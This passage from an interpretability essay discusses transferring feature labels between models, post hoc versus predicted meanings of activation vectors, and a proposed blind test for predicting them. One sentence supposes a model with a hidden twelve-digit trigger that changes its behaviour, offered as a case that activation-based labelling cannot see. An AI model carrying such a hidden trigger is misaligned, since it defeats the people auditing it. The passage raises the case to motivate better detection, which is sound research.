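The predictions for months and chords required someone to choose a family of concepts first, and the zero-shot token directions required a list of class names. Transferred labels have the same limitation, because a new model can only receive labels that someone has already attached to the old one.

A transferred label can also mislead when the atlas has no entry for what a vector represents. Suppose the atlas covers two directions, "chess" at (1, 0, 0) and "dreams" at (0, 1, 0), and the new model has a vector (0.1, 0.2, 0.97) for something the atlas lacks. If we rank the labels by cosine, "dreams" comes first, although about 95% of the vector's squared length lies outside the span of the atlas's two directions. Reporting this share along with the label would be better, because we could then at least predict that the vector stands for something absent from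 the old model's dictionary.

Making the list longer might not be enough, because the list may not be stable. Barez and colleagues say that one failure mode of sparse autoencoders is that their features change with the random seed. An entry that seems to have no name may therefore be an accident of one training run.

One reply is that a researcher could predict a vector's activity without naming its meaning. They could predict that the vector will be active on fifty particular texts and inactive on fifty others, and we could score this without agreeing on what the first fifty have in common. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. On this view, we should expect to need new concepts, and people may be able to learn them.

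Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that stating an activation's meaning in advance depends on a conjecture they call the principle of explanatory optimism. It holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. If the conjecture is false, we could still predict when a vector will be active, but we couldn't say what it means.

### What the later layers do

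A label can be right about the inputs that activate a vector but wrong about the vector's effects, as with the dictionary entry that responded to bidding but promoted "war". So anyone who states what a vector means must say whether the claim is about inputs, effects or both.

This makes prediction harder but not impossible, because a researcher who has the vector will often have the weights of the later layers too. At the last layer, the unembedding is enough for prediction, and at earlier layers the Jacobian lens gives an average effect.

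Even when a label transfers well between models, the directions it names can have different effects. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own direction for a word, the side effects in the two models correlated at only about 0.45. Two models can both have a direction that promotes "dog", but those directions can differ considerably in which other words they make more likely.

A correct label can also go out of date. If fine-tuning changes the later layers, the same vector may have a different effect, even if the same inputs still produce it.

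### Is the gap only a matter of degree?

One could object that the distinction between post hoc labels and predictions is overdrawn, since a post hoc label that holds for new inputs is already a prediction. After researchers fit a probe to a few hundred French and English sentences, they can predict its output on millions of new ones. Most scientific concepts begin this way, as names given after observation and then tested on new cases. On this view, labels differ only in how many observations of a vector they require. Existing methods might need thousands, better ones might need ten, and an a priori assignment would need none.

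This is largely right, and it is a good reason not to dismiss post hoc labels. But having no observations can be a different kind of problem from having only a few. Suppose a model has learned to behave differently whenever a text contains a certain twelve-digit number. If that number never occurs in a researcher's texts, the corresponding vector may never be active, leaving the researcher no activations to label. A method that works from the weights, or from the positions of other vectors, could in principle still describe the vector.

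Labels assigned after the fact also tend to fail on inputs unlike those used to find them. For example, a truth probe fitted to affirmative statements did worse than guessing on negated ones.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend late discovery differently. They argue that a network can generalise only by picking up regularities in its training data. A table of a pendulum's positions, for example, reduces to an equation and a starting position. If a network has learned such a regularity, its internal computation already contains an explanation of its behaviour, whether or not anyone has looked. Researchers who find the explanation years later haven't made it up, so the delay is not a defect in the explanation.

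Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the model's activations at every layer, not just its outputs. This standard is demanding, but like the reconstruction score of a natural language autoencoder, it doesn't guarantee that the explanation's words are true. They also require a representation to correspond to some feature of the input, so the names given to representations have to be tested separately.

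They also argue that the underlying explanation is unique, but the dictionaries for points on a circle showed that several descriptions can fit the same activations equally well. They grant that a network may contain no interesting explanation if it has memorised its answers or relies on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

Even if they are right, their view shows only that post hoc labels are not inventions. It gives us no way to find the labels sooner. If anything, it makes the failure to predict them more pressing, because a good enough theory could predict a fact that exists before anyone looks.

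### A blind test

A hypothetical test can make the standard for prediction concrete. A laboratory trains a model and lets nobody examine it. A referee randomly draws 200 vectors from several layers, some from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and some in random directions. Contestants receive the vectors, the model's weights and a sample of the training text. They may calculate with the weights but not run the model on any text. The referee can also give them a fixed number of activations for known words, called anchors.

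For each vector, the contestants write down which inputs will activate it, what adding it will do to the output, and over what range of strengths that effect will hold. They may also answer that the vector has no meaning, which could well be correct for a random direction. The referee seals the answers before recording any activations for the contest.

To score the claims about inputs, writers who see only the sealed statement write texts that fit it and near misses. If the statement is "cooking instructions", the near misses should include repair manuals full of quantities. The score is the chance that a fitting text activates the vector more strongly than a near miss does. To catch statements that are too narrow, readers also use each statement to try to pick out the texts that most strongly activate the vector from a large mixed collection.

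To score the claims about effects, the referee adds each vector at the stated strengths while the model answers a hundred prompts. Judges then try to match the outputs to the statements blind. Some outputs come from random vectors of the same length, so a statement can't score well just because steering disturbs the model.

The scores need two comparisons. Shuffling the statements among the vectors shows how well vague statements do by luck, and ordinary post hoc labels for the same vectors show what is possible with observation. The result is the share of this distance that the blind statements cover:

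$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{blind} - \text{shuffled}}{\text{post hoc} - \text{shuffled}}$$

If the blind statements score 0.62, the shuffled ones 0.50 and the post hoc labels 0.86, the share is (0.62 − 0.50) / (0.86 − 0.50), or about a third.

Changing what the contestants receive would show which premise matters most. Without weights or anchors, the rotation argument implies they can do no better than guess. If a few thousand anchors raise the scores sharply, the unknown orientation was the main obstacle. If the scores stay low, the contestants probably don't know which features the model has. If they score well on inputs but poorly on effects, that would suggest the difficulty lies in the later layers. The referee should also repeat the test on a second model trained from a different random start, because success on one model may be due to chance.

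### The closest existing studies

The study with the procedure most like this test, *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026), makes no claims about meaning. Chen, Zhu and Wang tried to forecast which parts of a model would matter for a task after fine-tuning. Some engineers find the parts that matter for a task and train only those, but if the task is new to the model, different parts may matter after training.

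Their method begins with a very small trial, which fine-tunes the model on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate. This gives a change in the weights, Δθ, which they assume points roughly towards the final weights. They then extend it by a factor K and estimate each part's final importance as

$$E_{\text{final}} \approx E_{\text{now}} + \tfrac12\big[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

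where S measures how fast the importance changes as the weights change. For example, if a part has an importance of 2, and this grows at a rate of 1 at the start and 3 at the end over a distance of 4, the forecast is 2 + ½(1 + 3) × 4 = 10. Nobody knows the right K beforehand, so they average the results for ten values.

They tested the forecasts on Mistral-7B by fine-tuning only the top-ranked fifth of the weights. On arithmetic problems, the model reached 98.8% accuracy with the forecast ranking, 87.2% with a ranking from the trial model, 55.8% with a ranking from the original model and 43.8% with randomly chosen weights. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the trial, although the forecast's advantage grew on harder problems.

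These accuracies are indirect evidence, since a ranking can be useful without being an accurate forecast. Chen and colleagues checked the forecast directly by comparing their top 50 components with the top 50 in a model after full fine-tuning. The two lists overlapped more when the trial used 1% of the data than when it used 10%, but the overlap fell when the trial used only one or two examples.

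| Study | What the researchers took from the new model first | What they predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and Brostow | Directions for 6,000 other words | Side effects of a held-out word's direction | Correlation of 0.72 to 0.78 |
| Puri and colleagues | Activations on 500,000 texts | Which new texts match a concept | Average precision of 0.36 to 0.49 |
| Chen and colleagues | A trial fine-tune on 1% of the data | Which weights will matter after training | 98.8% accuracy on arithmetic, against 55.8% without a forecast |

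The blind test would combine features of all three studies. Contestants would commit to their answers in advance, as Chen and colleagues did, predict the effects of vectors they had not observed, as Murphy and Brostow did, and describe concepts that need not be single words, as Puri and colleagues did. The test would also use vectors drawn at random, whereas Puri and colleagues and Murphy and Brostow began with a known concept and looked for its vector. Starting from the vector is harder because the right answer may be a concept that nobody has listed.
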